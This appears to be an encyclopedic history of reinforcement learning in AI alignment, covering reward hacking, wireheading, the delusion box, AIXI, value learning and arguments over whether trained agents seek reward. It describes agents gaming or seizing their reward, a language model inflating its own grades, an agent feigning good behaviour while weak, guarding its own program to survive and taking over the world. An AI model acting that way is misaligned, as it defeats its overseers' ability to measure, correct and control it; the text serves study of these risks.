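# AI alignment research and reinforcement learning: a history of dependence on capability-advancing methods

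## Reinforcement learning and the two aims of research

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it more reward, a number that scores its behaviour during training. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the field to control engineering and the psychology of animal learning. For most of its history, researchers applied RL to games, robots and physical processes. Since 2019 they have also applied it to language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

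Early writers on AI safety took RL's reward-maximising agent as their main example of a design that could go badly wrong. From 2017, other safety researchers began using RL to make AI systems follow human wishes. Their method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), takes its reward from a model of human judgements, and it became a standard part of training commercial language models. Since 2024, companies have also relied on RL to make those models better at mathematics and programming. RL therefore serves both safety and capability, and people in the field disagree about how much each kind of work has depended on the other.

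### The loop and its objective

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook, divides every problem into an agent, which learns and decides, and an environment, which is everything else. At each step, the agent receives an observation of the environment's current state and picks an action. One step later, the environment returns a reward and a new observation. The agent picks actions according to a policy, a rule that gives a probability for each possible action in each state. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates learning with a thermostat. At first it switches the heater on and off more or less at random, and over many attempts it settles on heating when the room is below 70°F, because doing so has brought more reward.

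The aim of training is the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write J(π) for this quantity. For a task with no fixed end it is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R_{t+1}\right]$$

Here π is the policy, t counts the steps from zero, and R_{t+1} is the reward that follows the action at step t. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later is worth about 35 per cent of an immediate one. Σ adds up the discounted rewards over all steps, and 𝔼 averages that sum over everything left to chance, including the starting state, the policy's random choices and the environment's responses.

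The designer can specify the goal in this formula only through the reward, R. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the textbook's chapter on the loop, gives the example of a chess program that is rewarded for taking pieces and might learn to take them even if it loses the game.

### A cleaning robot and its points

Suppose a robot works on a floor of three squares, with one piece of dirt on each. Its designers give it one point for every piece it collects and set the discount factor γ to 0.9. At each step the robot can pick up a piece, stand still, or tip out its bin, which puts one piece back on each square.

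A robot that cleans the floor and then stands still earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A robot that collects the three pieces, tips them out and starts again earns 2.71 in its first round of four steps. Each later round is discounted by a further factor of 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, so its total is 2.71 / (1 − 0.656), or about 7.88. J includes no penalty for tipping the pieces out, so training that maximises J will favour the second robot for its higher total.

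Russell and Norvig (1995), in the widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, warned in a footnote that an agent scored on the dirt it cleans up would bring in a load of dirt each morning. They explained that a designer might choose this bad measure because weighing dirt is easier than determining how clean a floor is. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of a later edition, the agent dumps its dirt and collects it again, and the book recommends awarding a point for each clean square at each time step instead.

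Researchers call this sort of behaviour, in which a system earns high reward in a way its designers did not intend, reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) defines it precisely, using the example of a robot that chooses which rooms to clean. The designer has a true reward in mind but trains the robot on a simpler proxy. Hacking is possible exactly when the true reward ranks one set of rooms above another and the proxy ranks them the other way round. Suppose the true reward is 1 for cleaning the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen. Cleaning the kitchen alone is then better than cleaning the other two, which total 2.5, so a proxy that ranks the pair higher will reward the robot for the worse choice.

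The dirt example has the same reversal if the true reward is points for clean squares. The robot that cleans and stops collects 1 point, then 2, then 3 at every later step, for a discounted total of 27.1. The robot that keeps tipping out its bin collects 1, 2, 3 and 0 points in each round, for a discounted total of about 15.2, although it scored higher when the reward counted dirt.

More drastically, a robot that can reach its points counter could rig it to record the maximum at every step and leave the floor as it is.

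| Policy | One point per piece of dirt collected | One point per clean square per step |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor, then stand still | 2.71 | 27.1 |
| Clean, tip out the bin, clean again | 7.88 | 15.2 |
| Rig the counter | 10 | 30 |

Wireheading is the extreme form of reward hacking, in which an agent takes control of the reward signal itself. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trace the term to experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected food. Sutton and Barto's framework rules out wireheading by assuming that the agent cannot arbitrarily change how its reward is computed. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, object that a real reward has to come from something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors,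 which an agent with a wide enough range of actions could tamper with.

Africa and Ting prove a general version of the point. Suppose the highest possible reward in a step is 1, and honest work brings at most r on average, where r is less than 1. An agent that tampers now and keeps tampering gets 1 at every step. An agent that works honestly for one step gives up at least 1 − r on average and can at best get 1 at every step afterwards, so tampering wins at any discount factor below 1. The proof assumes that tampering is possible in every state. The conclusion doesn't hold without that assumption, so Africa and Ting look for a remedy in systems whose agents cannot get at their reward. Ordinary reward hacking calls for a better reward instead. In the table, counting clean squares rather than dirt ranks the honest robot above the one that tips out its bin, but still below the one that rigs the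 counter.

The use of "wireheading" varies in borderline cases. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing any mess. They attribute this failure to imperfect perception and reserve "wireheading" for cases where the agent replaces the reward mechanism. Africa and Ting's definition also covers interference with how the reward is observed, so it could include the robot that closes its eyes.

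### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first pretrain the model on a huge quantity of text, much of it from the web, adjusting it to give higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller body of material chosen for a purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Lambert puts the number of examples at about 10,000 in the usual recipe when ChatGPT appeared, and at about a million in Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024. RL can follow as a further stage of fine-tuning, because producing text fits the loop described above. The model is the agent, each token is an action, and the finished answer receives a score.

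*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes text generation in the terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the user's prompt plus the text so far, and the environment only adds the chosen token to it. In the most common setup, the reward is zero at every step until the last, when the whole answer gets one number. According to Lambert, many developers simplify further by treating the complete answer as a single action and dropping the discounting.

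One of the oldest RL algorithms, REINFORCE, then needs only one line, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as

$$\nabla_{\theta}J(\theta)\approx\big(R(x,y)-b(x)\big)\,\nabla_{\theta}\log\pi_{\theta}(y\mid x)$$

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the model's answer and R(x, y) is the answer's score. The network's adjustable numbers are θ, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to that answer. The symbol ∇_θ is the direction of change in θ that raises the quantity after it fastest. The baseline b(x) is a reference score, often an average of earlier ones. If the baseline is 0.4, an answer that scores 1 gets a push of +0.6 and becomes more likely, while an answer that scores 0 gets a push of −0.4 and becomes less likely. Every token in the answer gets the same push, including those that had no effect on the score, and working out which tokens mattered remains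 an open research problem.

The formula does not depend on where R comes from. R may come from a model of human preferences, as in RLHF, or from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs a software test, as in RL with verifiable rewards. Researchers usually classify RLHF as alignment research and RL with verifiable rewards as work on reasoning ability, yet the update to the network can be identical.

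The reward can also come from the model's own assessment of its work, which lets the model raise its reward by inflating that assessment. Africa and Ting trained two small open models with REINFORCE and had them grade their own answers between 0 and 1. When the grade served as the reward, one model's reward for summarising news articles rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05. With an outside measure as the reward, both figures were about 0.20. Some of the gap was overconfidence, since models whose grades had no effect on reward also overrated their summaries, by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. The models only had to write down a high number, on three simple tasks, so the result is better evidence that the incentive works than that large commercial models act on it.

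### Alignment research, capability research and dependence

Alignment research is meant to make AI systems do what their designers or users intend. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the goal for language models as bringing their behaviour into line with human values and desires. Capability research is meant to make AI systems able to do more. Both definitions depend on the work's purpose, and one project can serve both purposes. Giving the cleaning robot points for clean squares is alignment research, while building it a faster arm is capability research. A better camera for spotting dirt could be either, since it makes the reward more accurate and the robot more competent.

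Alignment research can depend on capability research by borrowing its methods. Lambert and colleagues trace RLHF's optimisation methods to control theory, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that its training stage usually runs an ordinary deep RL algorithm on the learned reward. Although borrowing does not by itself speed up capability research, it does bring in assumptions. A control problem normally has a clear measure of success, such as the energy a machine consumes, whereas human preferences have no measure as clear. Lambert and colleagues attribute the primary risk of learning human preferences for language models to this change of domain.

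Safety researchers may also need capable systems to study. A robot too clumsy to tip out its own bin will never show the fault described above. Amodei and colleagues argued in 2016 that an agent may have to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way, which might explain why so few people had studied the problem. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) could analyse why an arbitrarily intelligent agent would short-circuit its reward sensor without needing such an agent to study. But their mathematics cannot establish whether a particular training method produces the behaviour in a particular network, so researchers who want to know that have a reason to seek access to stronger models, and perhaps to build them.

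In a third sense, the reliance runs in the opposite direction, with developers coming to depend on results from safety work that make systems more useful. Lambert and colleagues present RLHF as a way to make language models "easier to use and more effective", which describes a product improvement as much as a safety measure. Lambert later observed that in practice people study how well RLHF improves specific skills, and seldom how faithfully a model reflects specific values. A capability externality is a gain in general capability, or in the pace of AI progress, that arises as a side effect of safety work. Greater usefulness alone does not establish one, since a model that stops ignoring its instructions is a better product even if it can solve no new problems. Whether better products then draw more money and talent into capability research is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

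### RL in AI since 2013

RL had successes before deep learning, including a strong backgammon program in the 1990s. Its modern period starts in 2013, when Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind combined an older RL method with a deep neural network and trained it to play Atari video games. Within a few years, researchers had also applied deep RL to Go. Rewards in this period mostly came from a game's score or winning.

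In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied RLHF to language models. Researchers next used it to train models to summarise text, then to answer general questions, and by the end of 2022 the public could use ChatGPT, a model trained with this method.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, date from 2024, beginning with OpenAI's o1. *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) calls RL with verifiable rewards a major driver of the recent gains in mathematics, programming and scientific problem solving, and *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) credits RL with improving both reasoning and alignment. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a detailed training recipe with its R1 model in 2025. Lambert reports that as reasoning models developed into agents that write software, the computing power developers use after pretraining continued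 to grow rapidly, especially in the RL stages.

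## Hibbard's 2001 proposal and the theory of reward-maximising agents

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published a column on how to make superintelligent machines safe for humanity. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) recalls that the column was mainly about the politics of safe AI and described a technical solution, which used reinforcement learning, only informally.

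The plan, which Yudkowsky quotes in *Magical Categories*, had two steps. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then wire the recogniser into more complex machines as their source of reward, positive when people were happy and negative when they were unhappy. In today's terms, the first step uses labelled examples to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, and the second is RL with the classifier's output as the reward. RLHF has much the same outline, with a reward model in place of the happiness recogniser.

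### Smiles, tanks and labels

In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), circulated a draft book chapter that used Hibbard's plan as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a powerful enough machine with such a recogniser would tile the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiling faces, because the recogniser might count every picture as a happy person.

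Yudkowsky supported the worry with a story about the US Army that he admits may not be true. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of empty forest. The network then correctly sorted 100 new photographs. When the Pentagon tried it on other pictures, it did no better than chance. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

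In an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) objected that he had never proposed using a network like the Army's. He wrote that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, its recogniser would read faces better than people do and would not mistake a molecular picture for a face. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) added that RL is a framework for separating a machine's motives from its means, so a weakness in one kind of neural network is not an argument against RL. He also accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a human face.

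Yudkowsky (2006) agreed in reply that a superintelligence could tell human smiles from molecular smiley faces, since even a simple program can compare the pixels of two pictures and find that they differ. He was concerned about whether the machine would classify them as its designers wanted. If the training data label three smiles as positive and some dogs, cats and boats as negative, one rule that fits the labels accepts only human smiles, while another also accepts molecular smiley faces. The data don't favour either rule because they include no molecular faces, and more computing power would not supply the missing information.

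The number of possible classification rules grows quickly with the size of the pictures. A two-by-two black-and-white picture has four pixels, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible pictures. Each could be positive or negative, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to classify them all. If ten of the pictures are labelled, six remain undecided, so 2⁶ = 64 classifications still fit the labels. *Magical Categories* makes the same calculation for pictures 256 pixels on a side. There are 2^65,536 such pictures and 2^(2^65,536) ways to classify them.

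The count proves that labels alone cannot pick out the intended rule. A learning system could still pick a good one, because every learning method favours some rules over others, a tendency called its inductive bias. Yudkowsky also says that the choice depends on how the AI performs induction. Hibbard was in effect betting that the biases of future recognisers would match people's judgements closely enough, but in 2006 neither man could test that on a system resembling the ones they had in mind.

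Hibbard had already changed his design in a 2004 paper, which proposed that a machine should keep learning what human happiness is instead of relying on a fixed recogniser. One set of learning processes would recognise people and their happiness, and would be reinforced when the people it recognised agreed with its judgements. Another set would learn how to behave, with the human happiness recognised by the first set as its reward. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem to the definition of agreement, because a machine might now fill space with molecular loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" if it counted their output as agreement.

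### The error that Hibbard conceded

In his 2012 note, Hibbard admitted a different mistake. By 2008 he wanted a superintelligent machine to value the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds. He now accepted that such a machine would maximise its reinforcement by modifying humans to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the argument about smiley faces, and considered it moot now that he had admitted the true error.

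The machine in this scenario reads people correctly and does not tamper with its own sensors. The cleaning robot would have a comparable fault if it locked everyone out of the room to keep the floor clean. It would still count the clean squares accurately and earn its points.

Yudkowsky had made a very similar point at the end of *Magical Categories*. He imagined that Hibbard had managed to convey exactly which facial expressions count as smiles. While the machine was weak, it would seem to work, because it could produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it was powerful enough, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles. A reader commented on the essay that the programmers' few smiles would be worth almost nothing to the machine compared with those it could produce later, so its early good behaviour would more likely be a way of tricking them. If so, testing the machine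 while it is weak offers little reassurance about how it will behave once it is powerful.

Hibbard credited neither of these remarks. He called his mistake a specific example of a general problem with RL and cited page 239 of Marcus Hutter's 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* and a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. Both works belong to the theory of perfect reward maximisers, which starts from Hutter's agent, AIXI.

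### AIXI

AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that plans as well as possible in an environment it does not yet know. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes AIXI's basic loop of actions, observations and rewards, which is the same loop as in Sutton and Barto's textbook.

The agent treats each hypothesis about its environment as a computer program. It keeps every program that would have produced all its observations so far, and gives a program n bits long the weight 2⁻ⁿ. A program three bits shorter than another therefore counts for eight times as much, so the agent leans towards simple explanations. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), write the value of a history h, which is the full record of past actions and observations, in a form that combines to

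$$v(h)=w(t,|h|)\,u(h)+\max_{a}\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v(hao)$$

Here u(h) is the utility of the history h, rated from 0 to 1. For an RL agent, this is the latest reward. The weight w sets how much that utility counts, given the length of h, when the agent plans at time t. ρ(o | ha) is the probability of observation o after history h and action a, according to the weighted programs. The agent calculates the average value of what could follow each action, assuming it will choose the best action at every later step, and takes the action with the highest average.

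No computer can carry out this calculation in full, because it ranges over all possible programs. Theorists still use AIXI because if a perfect planner would do something its designers dislike, the problem must be its goal rather than incompetence. The *Delusion Box* entry on an AI wiki credits Yudkowsky with an early argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and that its users could then no longer train it through that channel.

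### Learning a goal instead of receiving one

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that in the real world RL can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. Human goals are different, so highly intelligent agents of this kind would often work at cross-purposes to people. He proposed value learners, which try to discover an unknown utility function and maximise that instead. In simplified notation, a value learner chooses

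$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{h}P(h\mid a)\sum_{u}P(u\mid h)\,u(h)$$

The first sum runs over the complete histories that could follow the action, each weighted by its probability. The second runs over the candidate utility functions, and P(u | h) is the probability that u is the right one given that history. The formula no longer has a reward term, but a reward can still appear in the history as evidence about u if the designer wants it to.

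*Value learners and wireheading* explains the formula with a drone that delivers sandwiches. Suppose the drone thinks its customer is equally likely to be at home or at the office. A correct delivery scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and asking where the customer is subtracts 0.1. If the drone guesses, its expected score is 0.5. If it asks, it will know the address by the time it delivers, so its expected score is 0.9. Asking comes out ahead only because the formula evaluates a plan using the beliefs the drone will have at the end. If the formula used the drone's starting beliefs throughout, either delivery would have an expected score of 0.5, and asking first would only reduce it by 0.1.

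Dewey's formula leaves the designer the hard job of supplying P(u | h), a rule for what counts as evidence about the goal. Hibbard and Yudkowsky had argued over a similar problem.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau made the wireheading argument precise. They imagined a device, the delusion box, that sits between the environment and the agent's senses and can change any observation. Each action has two parts. One acts on the world as usual, and the other is a small program that the box runs. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. They then considered four agents that differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

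| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward in each observation | Sets the reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal seeker | Observations that meet a fixed goal, the sooner the better | Produces those observations directly |
| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge seeker | Ruling out possible environments | Avoids constant use |

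For the reinforcement learner, let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth more than P × 1, since the reward will be 1 if the box is there. Not using it is worth less than Pr̄ + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes perfect reward in a world with no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

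$$P>P\bar r+(1-P),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest behaviour earns an average reward of 0.5, the agent departs from it once it is two-thirds confident that the box exists. If the average is 0.9, the agent needs about 91 per cent confidence. A higher average reward raises the threshold, but enough evidence still leads the agent to depart from honest behaviour unless that behaviour already earns the maximum.

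The goal seeker will cheat at a much lower probability, because its utility halves with every step it waits. If reaching the goal takes ten steps in the world and faking the observations takes four, a probability above 2⁴⁻¹⁰, or about 1.6 per cent, is enough. The agent cheats even though it has no reward signal, because Ring and Orseau define its goal in terms of what it observes. The knowledge seeker does not cheat, because it tries to find out which environment it is in, and a box that hides the world would stop it from ruling any out.

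Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's own program. In a simplified case, the only alternative to the original program is a "simpleton" that sets the box to give zero reward. An optimal RL agent with the box already gets a reward of 1 at every step, so it can lose reward only by losing its program. It therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It is also well equipped to survive, because it has replaced only the reward and can still see the rest of the world accurately, whereas the goal seeker and the prediction seeker blind themselves.

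These results are less rigorous than the notation might suggest. Ring and Orseau call them "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. In a footnote, they assume that the agent has already explored enough to be as confident as necessary that the box exists. A decade later, a main point of disagreement was whether a real system would ever explore that far.

### Value reinforcement learning

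Hibbard answered the delusion box by defining utility over the agent's model of the world rather than its observations. An agent that wants a clean floor gains nothing by rigging the counter if it knows that doing so leaves the floor dirty. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* concedes that this requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems. For example, it may mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself while drying its hair.

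Everitt and Hutter accepted that such an agent would not wirehead, but doubted that anyone could write down its utility function for a goal as vague as making humans happy. Dewey's value learners avoid that difficulty, but can still have an incentive to interfere with the evidence. Suppose the sandwich drone always succeeds at the customer's home but only 60 per cent of the time at the office. If it asks honestly, it can expect an average of 0.8, ignoring the cost of asking. If it forges a message reading "home", and its rule for evidence is to take all messages at face value, it can expect 1. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) works out when some kinds of value-learning agent have this problem and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

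In 2016, Everitt and Hutter proposed value reinforcement learning, which keeps the reward signal but treats it as evidence about the true utility function. A human or a program judges the state of the world, s, and issues an inner reward. The agent sees only an observed reward, r, which differs from the inner reward if the agent has tampered with its sensors. The agent therefore holds two beliefs. B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe r in state s. C(r | s) is the probability that r is the true reward for s, given what the agent believes about the true utility function.

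Suppose a chess program gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, and has rigged its sensor to read 1. It can predict the reading with certainty, so B(r = 1 | s) is 1. If it has no information about which positions count as wins, C(r = 1 | s) is only one third. Everitt and Hutter forbid every action that could lead to such a mismatch, so the designer does not have to list the ways of tampering with a sensor or inspect the agent's internal workings for signs of tampering.

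The ban is essential. Without it, they prove, the value of each action is exactly what it would be for an ordinary RL agent, so treating reward as evidence achieves nothing by itself. With the ban in place, C can stand in for B, and for every candidate utility function u

$$\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=\sum_{r}C(r\mid s)\,\frac{C(u)\,C(r\mid s,u)}{C(r\mid s)}=C(u)$$

The left side is the belief in u that the agent expects to hold after it sees its reward, and the right side is its belief now. An action can bring information, but the agent cannot choose one in order to push its beliefs in a convenient direction. Everitt and Hutter compare this with looking in a fridge. Seeing milk there tells you that there is milk, but deciding to look should not. Tampering would be like holding a photograph of milk in front of your eyes. The value of an action then reduces to

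$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

which contains no observed reward for the agent to inflate.

The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and assumes that at least one permitted action exists. It also requires B and C to agree whenever the sensors are accurate, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee this robustly. The result does not address the error Hibbard had conceded. An agent that comes to believe human satisfaction is the true utility can still modify humans while leaving its sensors intact.

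### Setting RL agents aside

Yudkowsky told Hibbard in 2006 that he saw a technical problem with using RL "to do pretty much anything". Two years later, in *Magical Categories*, he wrote that a solution would have to "step outside the paradigm of induction on human-labeled training data". He also wanted to abandon hand-written definitions, but he did not say in the essay what should replace them.

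Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) discussed RL agents in a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a MIRI paper. They wrote that such an agent might take over its own reward function, and that it might never become superintelligent because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its hardware. For these reasons, they chose to discuss future systems with utility functions over states of the world instead. The claim about the reward function follows from Ring and Orseau and from Dewey. The claim about hardware is shakier, since Ring and Orseau had found that an RL agent whose program is part of its environment will guard that program above everything else.

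Moving to utility functions did not remove the older difficulty either. Muehlhauser and Helm themselves argue that a powerful machine designed to maximise the satisfaction of human desires might rewire people to be fully satisfied while lying quietly on the ground. This is nearly the same error that Hibbard conceded, although the machine has no reward signal.

Other theorists kept working with RL. Everitt and Hutter called it the most promising framework for controlling generally intelligent agents, in a paper that also explained why it fails. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018), they noted that critics often call RL inherently unsafe, then sorted the sources of misalignment into types and described ways to remove each one. By then Everitt had joined DeepMind, one of the companies doing the most to advance RL.

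All this work depended on capability theory, since AIXI began as an account of general intelligence and the agents in the delusion-box paper are variants of it. The work gave safety researchers a clear account of why a competent planner might take control of its reward. It is hard to see what it added to capabilities, because nobody could run these agents. RLHF, the practical method that arrived in 2017, went back to human labels and RL, the combination that Yudkowsky had wanted to leave behind. By 2022 some critics were describing it as plain RL again.

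### Does training produce a reward maximiser?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes that conclusions about ideal agents apply to trained ones. He calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. AIXI fits this definition. Turner accepts that it would kill its users and then wirehead forever, but he does not think real RL training leads towards anything like it.

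Turner's argument starts from what reward does during training. In the REINFORCE update, reward adjusts the probability of actions the system has taken. Suppose the cleaning robot has earned points only by picking up dirt. Training has strengthened whatever in its network led it to notice dirt, approach it and pick it up. Rigging the counter would bring the highest total, but if the robot has never tried that, no update has directly reinforced doing so. Turner proposes calling reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid suggesting that an agent must want it.

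A more intelligent robot might work out what the counter does. Turner argues that by then it will care about something like putting rubbish away. It could foresee that rigging the counter would train it to rig the counter again, and that it would then put away less rubbish, which gives it a reason to leave the counter alone. He thinks most people avoid becoming drug addicts for a similar reason.

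RL theory contains theorems that guarantee a reward-maximising policy under certain conditions. One method, value iteration, keeps a table of estimated values for every state and repeatedly passes high values back to the states that lead there. If a drug on the other side of the world carries an enormous reward, that value eventually reaches the agent's present location and the agent sets off to get it. Turner objects that the conditions do not hold outside small problems, because a real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so a sensible one will never explore most of its options, including wireheading.

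This contradicts the assumption in Ring and Orseau's footnote. Their agent has explored enough to be confident that the box exists, and it acts on that knowledge because its equation compares all actions by predicted reward. Turner's agent may know about the box and still not want to use it, because knowing where reward comes from does not by itself change what training has strengthened.

Turner rejects the objection that, because training selects for systems that earn high reward, it should also select for systems that seek it. He argues that training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking the goal and seeking red things as much as it favours seeking reward. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing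 creatures that pursue it as their main aim.

In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust a policy without having it plan through a model of the environment. He expected the main lessons to extend further, but had looked at only a few systems that plan. He had not analysed what happens when RL starts from a pretrained language model. He also expected intelligent RL agents to care about reward to some degree, as some people do, and said he was not certain of his account. The essay reports no experiments.

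It also depends on keeping the agent away from its reward early in training. If a robot hits the reward button by accident, the update will make it more likely to do so again, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can understand the consequences. That isn't always possible. In Africa and Ting's experiment, inflating a grade was one of the models' ordinary actions, so REINFORCE could strengthen it directly. This result fits Turner's account of how reward works, but it weakens the hope that trained systems would leave their reward alone. Later reward hacking by language models raised the same difficulty on a larger scale.

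### The case for intervention in reward

Also in 2022, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne defended the older conclusion with a new argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Their idealised agent must learn its goal from observation. When people send a large reward to show that they like the state of the world, the agent may infer that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them.

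The cleaning robot could entertain two hypotheses of this kind: that its goal is a clean floor, or that its goal is a high number from the counter. As long as the counter is accurate, every observation fits both. The robot can separate them only by making their predictions differ, for instance by rigging the counter while the floor is dirty. The number will then be high, as the second hypothesis predicts. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no observation can refute the second hypothesis, so the agent has an incentive to intervene.

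The danger to people comes from what the agent might do to secure its reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) had already described an RL agent that takes over the world, neutralises anyone who could threaten it and then gives itself the maximum reward. In the University of Oxford's account, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent competes with people for energy and leaves them none to grow food. Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Decoder that humanity would likely not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced RL agent.

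The conclusion applies only to agents that plan in an unknown environment towards a goal they have learned, and Cohen and colleagues state that it holds only "given a few assumptions". A Towards AI summary, *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, describes some of these assumptions. The agent must have a wide range of possible actions, which rules out simple systems but perhaps not an advanced one with internet access. It must also be able to beat weaker opponents, including people, at any winnable contest. Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the outcome, including agents that consider only the near future, agents that imitate people and agents that avoid risk, and they raise concerns about each.

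Yudkowsky, Turner, and Cohen and colleagues all rely on the fact that the same training data fit many different goals. Yudkowsky concluded that a machine might adopt a goal its designers never imagined. Turner considers reward one of many candidates and sees no special reason to expect it to become a trained network's goal. Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable planner will take seriously the hypothesis that its goal is reward and cannot rule it out, which is enough to give it a reason to interfere. Their argument is stronger for systems that explicitly weigh hypotheses about their goal and plan accordingly, while Turner's is stronger for networks that mostly repeat what training has reinforced.

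Neither argument shows which description fits a given network. AIXI, the delusion-box agents and the value reinforcement learner all choose by comparing every available action, as their equations require. A trained network computes probabilities for its next action, and researchers cannot tell from the training formula whether it predicts reward in the process or what it would do if it could seize control of the reward's source. They had to train agents to find out, and some of their game-playing agents pursued the wrong goal very competently, although the reward in training had been correct.

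## Game-playing agents as test subjects, 2016 to 2022

By 2016, deep RL worked well enough for researchers to look for some of these failures in agents they had trained. Much of the progress had come from DeepMind, which started in London in 2010 and used RL in its Atari and Go programs. OpenAI started in late 2015 and within about a year released Gym and Universe, two toolkits for training and comparing RL agents. Both also employed safety researchers.

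The people studying RL's dangers worked alongside the people improving it, and some did both. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, came from the theory of universal agents. He wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence under Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI. At DeepMind, Legg co-wrote both the paper on DeepMind Lab, a set of environments for training agents, and a paper on safety tests for agents. Laurent Orseau, one of the inventors of the delusion box, later joined the company. Dario Amodei moved from Google to OpenAI in 2016 and worked on safety there.

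### Five problems for experiment

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in June 2016, with authors from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei and colleagues thought talk of superintelligent machines often led to imprecise speculation, and they looked for accident risks that researchers could study with existing methods. The paper uses an office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit it with turning philosophical concerns into a technical research agenda.

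| Problem | What goes wrong | The robot's version |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The reward ignores most of the environment | Knocks over a vase because that is quicker |
| Reward hacking | The reward has an easy solution that defeats its purpose | Covers a mess with something it can't see through |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the true goal costs too much to do often | Must tell stray sweet wrappers from stray phones without always asking |
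| Safe exploration | Trying things out does damage | Puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | New conditions differ from those in training | Uses harsh factory cleaning materials in an office |

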